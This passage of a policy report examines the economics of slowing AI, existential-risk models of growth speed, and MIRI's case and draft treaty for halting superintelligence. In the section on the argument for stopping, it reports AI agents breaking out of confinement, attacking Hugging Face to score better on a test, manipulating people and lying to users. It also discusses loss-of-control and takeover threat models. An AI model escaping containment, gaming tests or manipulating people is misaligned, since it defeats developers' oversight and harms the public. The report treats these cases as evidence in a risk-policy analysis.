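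This doesn't mean that the technology itself should improve more slowly. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that welfare would have been 0.42% lower if automation had advanced at half the speed, and 0.05% lower if Chinese exporters had improved at half the speed. A small tax discourages only the firms that would barely gain from automating and raises money the government can share out, whereas slower invention makes the technology worse for every user and raises nothing. By this reasoning, governments should slow the replacement of workers, not the progress of AI. An argument for slowing AI capabilities has to rest on something these models leave out, such as the risk of catastrophe.

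### What slowing down would cost

Slowing automation reduces the gains to people outside the affected jobs. In Lehr and Restrepo's estimates, the automation of routine jobs made other workers 8% better off, and the best tax reduced that gain by one or two percentage points. But these technologies were modest, and in Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation raises consumption by only 5.3% over 40 years. If AI brings cures for major diseases or doubles incomes within a decade, people will lose far more from each year of delay. AI that powerful would also displace workers faster, which makes slowing down more valuable. Neither paper shows which effect would be larger.

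A government could try to tax only the uses of AI that replace workers. Officials would then have to distinguish a system that replaces paralegals from one that helps them do more, but the same product may do both.

Firms might also move abroad or lose business to foreign rivals, and neither model allows for this. The country would then lose the jobs anyway and collect no tax. This objection is strong for software, call centres and other work that crosses borders easily, but weak for hospitals, building sites and local government. Lehr and Restrepo's formula also covers imports, so a tariff could in principle protect the first group, but customs officers can tax goods such as shoes far more easily than services such as legal work done overseas.

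### If the new jobs do not come

In both models, displaced workers eventually find good jobs elsewhere. In May 2026, Amodei gave a reason to expect the same with AI: if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10% and produce about ten times as much (Fortune, 2026). A month later, he wrote that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI reproduces human thinking so broadly.

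Automation can also reduce the number of people who work their way up to more productive jobs. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model an economy in which people learn in junior jobs before moving up. When machines take over junior tasks, people earn more of their lifetime pay late in their careers, so fewer choose careers that need long experience. If the machines are only just good enough for firms to adopt, output is permanently lower because the economy has too few experienced workers. Much better machines raise output and welfare. A tax that fades to zero would only postpone the loss, so preventing it would take a different remedy, such as support for junior jobs.

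The hardest case is AI that can do nearly all work, because there is no old equilibrium to return to and the disruption never ends. In the backlog example, re-employment falls to zero and ten million people stay out of work for good. Spreading the losses over ten years instead of five still helps, because it keeps each person in work for an extra two and a half years on average, or 25 million person-years in total.

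Much of the economic argument above fails in this case. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, workers want to borrow because they expect their incomes to recover. People who expect no recovery would rather save, so the efficiency argument for slowing down disappears and only the fairness argument remains. In Lehr and Restrepo's formula, the tax fades mainly because workers leave the disrupted jobs, but here they have no other jobs to move to. Lehr and Restrepo also prefer the tax to a bigger safety net because past disruptions hurt only a minority, so general benefits would mostly go to people who weren't affected. That reason no longer applies if AI displaces most workers. Extra time is then useful mainly for building a way to pay people who have no wages.

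### Policies for faster adaptation

Several groups proposed such measures in 2025 and 2026. Brookings, a Washington think tank, sorts them into four types: "brakes" on automation, "steers" that influence the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" such as the safety net, and "shifts" in the role of paid work and the ownership of wealth.

The most detailed plan from an AI company is the economic policy framework that Anthropic (2026) released in June. It ties the response to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would prepare with wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles instead of laying them off. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and pay for basic needs when those benefits run out. Anthropic would also support rules at that level to slow displacement if they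 applied to every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. If unemployment rose above any past peak, the options would include a universal basic income and taxes on AI use, though Anthropic does not yet endorse either.

Anthropic cites both economic models to support the tax credits, although the models are mainly about taxing the technology. The credits would affect the number of jobs lost in a similar way to a tax, but they cost the government money and, as Anthropic admits, can prop up unproductive firms. Amodei thinks governments should readily accept such inefficiencies, because the productivity gains from AI will probably offset them.

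Wage insurance comes closest to raising the re-employment rate in the backlog example, because it makes lower-paid jobs worth taking. In American evidence that Anthropic cites, it increased employment enough to pay for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

Retraining has a longer record. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic combined 56 randomised American studies in a review that Anthropic published. Offering someone a place raised their chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. On these figures, offering places to all five million people in the example's backlog at its peak would cost $65 billion and put 100,000 to 150,000 more of them in work. Programmes that train people for particular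 employers in a growing industry did several times better, but attempts to copy them often failed.

In research reported by the Harvard Gazette (2025), retraining raised displaced workers' earnings, but by less for those who aimed for occupations more exposed to AI. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) found that successful participants mostly gained higher wages without moving to a different kind of work. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes did best. Jacobs and Canedy doubt that the American retraining system could handle large moves between industries, which displacement by AI might require.

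Capital accounts and basic income would support people who find no new work. A capital account is an investment fund in a citizen's own name. The United States has begun to open them for newborns, and Anthropic wants to extend them to all working-age adults and fund them partly with shares in AI companies. The accounts take years to grow, so they would do little for someone who loses a job in 2027. A basic income could start faster, but it does nothing to bring people back into work. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, would rather spend the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services. If wages come to depend on such spending, the choice between paying people directly and creating jobs for them will depend less on money than on how much having a job matters.

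### What has AI done to jobs so far?

The clearest signs of displacement are among young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks to particular firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the most exposed degrees were initially 5 percentage points less likely to be employed and earned 13% less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

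Other researchers find no clear effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026 than in the previous four summers, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Fortune reported that Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant impact in July, in contrast to Amodei's warnings.

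These findings conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the loss shows up in earnings but not in the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all recent graduates, which would dilute an effect confined to a few degrees.

Irwin and Brown describe a larger shortfall: in November 2026 the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, who produced the figure, attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. They caution that higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Layoffs blamed on AI are far fewer. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and the latest data, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now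 Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. The average was about 5,000 a month, but October's total was only about 1,200. The count is a rough guide because companies have their own reasons for naming or not naming AI as the cause.

If AI mainly reduces hiring, unemployment may be a poor trigger for policy, because it could stay low while graduates settle for worse jobs. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labour force participation, but each move to the next stage of its plan depends mainly on the unemployment rate.

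In both models of automation, people starting a career can choose an unaffected occupation and experienced workers bear the losses, but in the early evidence the young seem to be losing most. A tax on automation could still help them by making it more worthwhile to hire a junior than to automate the work. Wage insurance would not, because a graduate looking for a first job has no earlier wage to insure.

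## Does moving faster through a dangerous period make it safer?

The risk of catastrophe may be a reason to speed AI up as well as a reason to slow it down. If the world is in danger as long as it stays at its present stage of technology, people who want to survive should try to leave that stage quickly. The fullest version of this argument is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner.

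### The time of perils

In the 1990s the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a story that might repeat on many planets. A species discovers science, almost at once gains the power to destroy itself, and then either learns to limit what it does or dies out. In a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, Sagan wrote that the lucky and prudent species "safely pass through the time of perils".

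The philosopher Derek Parfit explained in 1984 why surviving a dangerous period matters so much. He argued that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent every later generation from living. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He dates the dangerous era from the atomic bomb. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he called it "a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey" and compared it to a narrow ledge from which humanity cannot simply step back.

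### Why speed can lower the risk

Aschenbrenner (2019) sketched the formal argument in a preliminary draft with the same title, and he and Trammell later rebuilt it. By catastrophe they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, and they count only catastrophes that people cause. If δ is the hazard rate, the chance of survival is:

survival = exp(−∫ δ dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over time, and exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. A hazard of 1% a year for 20 years adds up to 0.2, and exp(−0.2) is about 0.82, so the chance of survival is about 82%.

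Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the hazard depends only on the overall level of technology, A, which keeps rising. Each level combines dangers, such as the ability to engineer a virus, with protections, such as vaccines. They can then add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

total risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress, and dividing by it gives the time the world spends at each level. Doubling the speed halves that time and so halves the risk. The world both reaches and leaves the most dangerous levels sooner, though reaching them sooner can make acceleration look reckless to the people living through it.

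In this model, survival is possible only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for its total over time to be finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe will eventually happen at the current speed, so going faster can't make survival less likely. Faster progress therefore either improves the odds of survival or leaves them unchanged.

Moving faster can still change when the catastrophe comes. Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) considers an invention that would end humanity soon after its discovery. If all progress happened a year earlier, the end would also come a year earlier. People would reach the better years sooner, but humanity would last one year less.

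The result also holds only if the world stays ahead of its original schedule. If faster progress is followed by an equal slowdown, the world reaches the next level of technology early and then waits there, which raises the risk if that level is more dangerous. A pause followed by rapid catching up could lower the risk, provided the world pauses at a fairly safe level and then moves quickly through a dangerous one.

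A permanent halt is eventually fatal in this model because it keeps the hazard at its present level forever. At 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 90% after a century, 37% after 1,000 years and under 1% after 5,000. Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

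This is an argument against permanently halting all technology, which the Statement on Superintelligence does not propose. A 20-year halt at a hazard of 0.1% a year would reduce the chance of survival by about 2%. A ban on only advanced AI would still allow vaccines, disease monitoring and diplomacy to improve.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is wealth. In their second model, a planner decides each year what fraction of possible consumption, x, people will enjoy. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protections such as pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing things. The hazard is:

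δ = constant × A^α × x^β

The exponents α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to consumption choices, respectively. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. A society could then make itself steadily safer by holding its consumption constant and spending all further gains on protection.

While people are poor, extra consumption matters a lot to them, so the planner accepts the risks of new technology. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises, peaks and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have described a similar one for pollution. The total risk can be finite only if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5,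 a central estimate from the economics literature.

Faster growth now helps in two ways. It shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and the prospect of a richer future gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety before the growth arrives.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 65%. If technology jumped ahead by ten years today, that chance would rise by only 0.7 percentage points. A 1.1% chance that the jump itself caused a catastrophe would cancel that gain. These figures aren't forecasts, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see.

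The hazard also falls slowly in this simulation. The formula implies that it eventually declines by 0.4% a year, so halving it takes more than 170 years. The cost keeps growing too, since consumption rises by only 0.8% a year while technology improves by 2%. If AI passed through its most dangerous stages within a few years, wealth that reduces the hazard this slowly would do little to protect people.

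Wealth may not make countries safer when they fear each other. In an online discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a society becomes. *Securing Posterity*, Aschenbrenner's version of the argument for general readers in Works in Progress, gives smallpox as a threat that wealth and innovation overcame. But a country can vaccinate its people without losing ground to its rivals, and it might lose ground if it forgoes a powerful weapon or AI system.

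### When each step is dangerous

Moving faster reduces *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. *Transition risk* comes from taking a particular step, however long one waits before it. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slope where rocks fall at random poses a state risk, so the fastest walker is the safest. A minefield poses a transition risk. Anyone who stands still is safe, and running across does not reduce the number of steps and may make the mines harder to spot.

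To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard also grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 0, speed doesn't affect the hazard. If it is 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed, as in economist Charles Jones's model of research as Russian roulette. If it is above 1, moving faster makes each step more dangerous.

Suppose that a dangerous stretch of technology takes 20 years at normal speed, with a hazard of 1% a year.

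| If speed doubles, the yearly hazard | ζ | Survival at half speed (40 years) | Survival at normal speed (20 years) | Survival at double speed (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 0 | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| doubles | 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| quadruples | 2 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

The dispute about AI is largely about which row applies. If speed doesn't affect the hazard, slowing down only prolongs the exposure. If doubling the speed quadruples the hazard, doing so raises the chance of disaster from 18% to 33%. If the hazard rises in proportion to the speed, changing the speed makes no difference, and survival depends on making each step safer or refusing to take the most dangerous ones. In Jones's model, the best policy can be to stop at a certain level of technology.

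Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article based on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to risk. That holds only if the risk builds up with time. If the risk comes from the steps themselves, going faster doesn't reduce it, because all ten still have to be taken.

Safety spending can make speed less dangerous. Once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as:

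ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)

In their simulation β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so the limit would be 5, and moving faster would help even if doubling the speed quadrupled the hazard. This happens because, in the model, one safety measure covers every risky experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works like that, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the effect. For a society that has not yet started to make sacrifices for safety, the limit is 1.

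Many technologies carry both kinds of risk. In the example above, suppose that a tenth of the 1% hazard is state risk and that the rest quadruples when speed doubles. The chance of survival is then highest at a third of normal speed, where it is 89%, compared with 82% at normal speed. A complete halt would let the state risk build up indefinitely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a paper revised that December, examine this balance and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They add, in a passage that the business publication 2PM reproduces in *Strategy* (2026), that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM infers that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. That doesn't follow, because a positive growth rate can still be much slower than today's.

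### When safety has its own timetable

In slides for an economics conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) spelled out what someone would have to believe for the argument to favour faster AI:

- AI will speed up technology across the board.
- The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than the speed of progress.
- Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

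They note that someone who accepts all of this could still favour strict rules on how people use AI, or a slowdown of only some kinds of it.

Each belief is open to doubt. AI that is better at designing viruses than vaccines would speed up the danger more than the protection. Differential technology development tries to avoid this by developing protective technologies first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' response to catastrophic risk falls far short of the best policy, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future.

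Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Safety improves over time regardless of technological progress, dividing the hazard by (1 + t)² after t years. Technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^k, where a larger k means faster growth. Total risk is finite when k is below 1 and infinite when it is above 1.

| Growth of technology | Total risk | Chance of survival |
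|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 1 | 37% |
| Slow (k = 0.5) | 2 | 14% |
| Fast (k = 1.5) | infinite | 0% |

The second model differs from the first only in that safety improves with time rather than with technology. A permanent halt made catastrophe certain in the first model, but here it gives the best odds of avoiding one, because safety keeps improving while the danger stops growing.

AI's safeguards depend on both time and technical progress. Passing laws, negotiating treaties and training inspectors take years, and faster AI does little to speed them up. Research on controlling AI may depend much more on technical progress, if Amodei is right that scientists learn more from capable models than from the weak ones of 2023. A slowdown helps most if the missing safeguards are mainly legal and political, and least if they are tools that only more advanced AI can help build.

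### Is there a safe period to hurry towards?

The case for speed is strongest if a safer world lies ahead, and Thorstad doubts that one does. He mainly disputes the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable. Many people who make that claim also think the risk of extinction this century is very high, and he argues that the two beliefs conflict. If every century carries a 20% risk, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries on average, so preventing extinction once adds relatively little to its expected future.

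The two beliefs fit together only if the risk soon drops sharply. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces this for a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving, but the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do. He calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century. If the period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century.

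Thorstad finds no good evidence that such a drop in risk is coming. People worry about the present because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more so. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. Thorstad thinks that even uniting all countries under one decision-maker would not be enough. A government that represents 5% of the world's people would then represent 20 times as many, which would give it at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction, and he thinks the risk has to fall by far more than a factor of 20.

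He considers the wealth argument one of the best, but raised several doubts about Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. The draft treated consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the threats that worry people most, such as rogue AI and bioterrorism, come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. And countries may never adopt the best policy, because each pays for its own precautions while most of the benefit goes to others.

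Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising an earlier model, and that they believe the current one is robust to his criticism. They are right about the source of the danger, since the hazard in the current model rises directly with technology. But they still assume that safety spending can outweigh the growing danger, which is close to what Thorstad questions. They defend the assumption by saying that without it a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, so the speed of growth would not affect survival. They have no such defence against the problem of bad policy, and concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slowing down the safer choice.

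If Thorstad is right that no safe period is coming, speeding up doesn't reduce the chance of long-term survival, which is already zero, but it may bring catastrophe much sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that when a catastrophe is certain, a society that stagnates at a low level of technology can last far longer than one that grows.

Thorstad does not examine whether AI might end the perilous period by putting civilisation under a single entity capable of managing the remaining risks. Gawdat hopes for something close to this, but handing over that much control would itself be an enormous transition risk.

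### Which kind of risk does AI pose?

Misuse of AI is mostly a state risk. Once criminals can get a model that helps them make a pathogen, the danger lasts until vaccines, screening and other defences catch up, so anything that speeds up those defences shortens the dangerous period.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models two sources of the risk of losing control over AI. Operating the current model adds risk with every month of use. Training a stronger model adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties, and this risk depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how quickly. Slowing down therefore leaves the training risk unchanged and adds more months of operating risk. A pause prevents new training risk while it lasts, but the operating risk continues because existing models remain in use. In Gan's model, a delay helps only if researchers use it to learn how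 to make AI safe.

With such research, the benefit could be large. Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the chance of irreversible loss of control is 75% if developers go at full speed for the 18 months between AI that fully automates programming and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Gan then considers a developer that does safety research first, follows the usual development path up to a year late, and keeps putting its spare computing power into safety, which lowers the risk to 8%.

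Both figures are based on judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, no policy can hold the hazard to roughly 1% a month with only a year's delay.

Other harms from AI may not require a single dangerous step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that smaller AI-induced harms slowly weaken economic and political structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This looks like state risk because the harm builds up over time. But moving faster may not reduce the risk, since societies that adopt AI faster may also weaken faster.

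Nobody has measured ζ for AI. For loss of control, it is probably above 1 when developers race each other. Testing a new model takes time, and a company in a hurry may use the model to build its successor before the tests are finished. With recursive self-improvement, several such steps could follow within months. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. Their argument for speed is therefore weakest for the first systems at a new level of capability, and stronger for the period after dangerous systems have spread.

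The risk of waiting also depends on when people wait. A year's delay reduces the chance of survival by 0.1% if the hazard is 0.1% a year, but by 11% if the hazard is 1% a month. The safest time to wait is therefore before dangerous AI exists, but if Amodei is right about how little researchers can learn from weak models, that is also when they would learn least from the extra time. The best time would be when models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how long that period will last, or whether it has already begun.

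## What is the case for stopping advanced AI, and what would a stop require?

People who want to stop AI think nobody should build superintelligence, at any speed, until scientists know how to do it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, have since drafted a treaty to implement a stop.

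### The argument for stopping

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control.
- Nobody can tell in advance which AI system will be the first that can do so.
- Nobody could undo the mistake.
- Development must therefore stop before anyone builds such a system.

The book claims that superintelligence would kill everyone if its makers used "anything remotely like current techniques". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) summarises the reasons alongside MIRI's draft treaty. An automated training process shapes an AI's behaviour by adjusting up to trillions of numbers, called weights. Nobody can set those weights by hand to give the AI a particular goal, so it may end up pursuing something its makers never intended.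 A superintelligence with such a goal might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of what it was doing.

Today's models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes later incidents. AI agents at OpenAI began breaking out of their confinement in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in a similar incident Anthropic's agents manipulated people. These cases show that training does not reliably keep AI within the limits its developers set. They are weaker evidence that a far more capable system would try to take over, since the agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test.

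The case for stopping advanced AI doesn't depend on being certain that it would cause a catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even this would justify a stop, because governments take strict precautions against far less likely disasters in fields such as nuclear power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports restraint but thinks the decision also depends on how much safer each year of waiting makes the next step, because waiting has dangers too (Carlsmith, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*).

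Developers learn what a model can do by training it and then testing it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, points out that nobody can predict a system's abilities beforehand or measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. His threshold for a "catastrophically dangerous" system is well short of superintelligence. It covers any system that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a system that would, or do either after modification.

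Barnett argues that training a dangerous model is nearly irreversible, even if nobody has used it yet. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run a copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies behind, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted them all.

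The conclusion follows only if nothing less drastic would work. Scher and colleagues doubt that better defences would be enough, because some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much easier to use than to defend against. The more serious alternative is to have AI do the research on *alignment*, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. Carlsmith accepts that danger but thinks any time gained by a slowdown should go mainly to safe, automated alignment research. Much of the disagreement about whether a stop should last a few years or several decades stems from disagreement about whether AI can do this research safely.

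### When would the ban end?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed. The organisers' own poll found that 64% of people agreed and 5% favoured the status quo, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

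Unlike the Statement's ban, an open-ended halt has no conditions for ending. In a survey of strategies, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a global pause during which people might either prepare for superintelligence or "fortify" the pause until it can last indefinitely (Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*).

The difference could be small in practice. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether the experts agree, or how many dissenters a broad consensus can include. If governments waited for near-unanimity, a minority of sceptics could keep the ban in place for generations. Carlsmith worries that very high standards would leave the world exposed to other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, while it waits.

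MIRI's draft gives more detailed conditions for lifting the ban. They may include strong controls on misuse, a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and a cautious, globally monitored project to carry on the work. World leaders could also require solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power, and each added condition would make the ban harder to lift.

### What the draft treaty requires

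The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A later section discusses whether rivals would keep such an agreement. The draft assumes distrust, so most of it describes ways for each side to check on the other.

Its first restriction is on the size of training runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations.

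| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 | Unrestricted |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty's upper limit would allow. The treaty would therefore forbid developers to train new models on a scale that several companies had already passed, but people could keep using existing ones.

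To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. Outside those centres, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, however small their share of the total. Inspectors would at first need physical access to check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the checking.

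The most contentious part is a ban on research that makes general AI more capable. A rough calculation shows why Scher and colleagues think the ban is needed. If 16 H100s each perform half a quadrillion operations a second, together they take about four years to perform 10^24 operations. But each year, better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what they were the year before. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. Barnett cites estimates as high as a sixtyfold cut each year, which would bring a similar reduction in only one year.

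Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided roughly two years' worth of improvement at once. The draft would therefore restrict the work of people able to advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

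The coalition would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. If anyone were still working towards superintelligence, it would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last for decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want a treaty that can run much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They admit that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, ending America's lead and hurting industry and financial markets. Inspections could also expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. Because the chips would not be destroyed, a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. They accept that danger so that people can keep using today's AI. They propose introducing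 the treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures, because governments do not yet have the political will for the rest.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett identifies 15 developments that could prevent governments from imposing these restrictions later, even if they wanted to, and judges how reversible each one is.

| Could governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
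| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less computing power; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, or the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | AI chips spread too widely to track; more countries make them; developers learn to train large models across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society depends on AI; world politics becomes more fragmented or hostile |
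| Possible | People defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to punish violations |

Most of the irreversible developments concern knowledge or software. A government can seize a data centre, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded or make researchers forget an algorithm. If a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. That means watching even small groups of chips, which is far harder and more intrusive than controlling training alone.

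Barnett recommends measures that would keep a halt possible without starting one, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". New AI chips would report their location, and small customers would rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Governments would limit the spread of chip-making equipment, share information with rivals, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. Many of these measures would also be needed to slow or steer AI, so someone who opposes a ban can still support them.

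Barnett advises governments to act early because he expects no clear warning before the point of no return. But the same reasoning would apply at any date, including 2023, when Amodei thinks a slowdown would have taught researchers little. It is stronger in late 2026, because AI already leads some of Anthropic's research and development, and Barnett's definition covers systems that substantially help to build dangerous successors. If today's best models already meet that definition, the treaty can't safely leave everyone free to use them, which removes a central concession in MIRI's plan.

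### Would a stop lead to a sudden jump?

Critics of a halt warn of an *overhang*, a stock of unused chips and ideas that builds up while training large models is banned. Developers could use all of it at once when the ban ends. If algorithms improved threefold each year during a five-year halt, the first training run afterwards would get 243 times as much out of each operation, and any new chips would add to that gain. Society would skip the intermediate systems, which researchers might have studied and which might have given everyone else time to adapt.

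*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a slowdown should instead take the world gradually through the range of capabilities in which work on reducing the risk is most useful. Carlsmith similarly prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability. Developers would have to show that the next system was safe enough before building it, and would never get permission to race ahead without limit. MIRI's research restrictions would also reduce the number of new ideas that accumulate during the halt.

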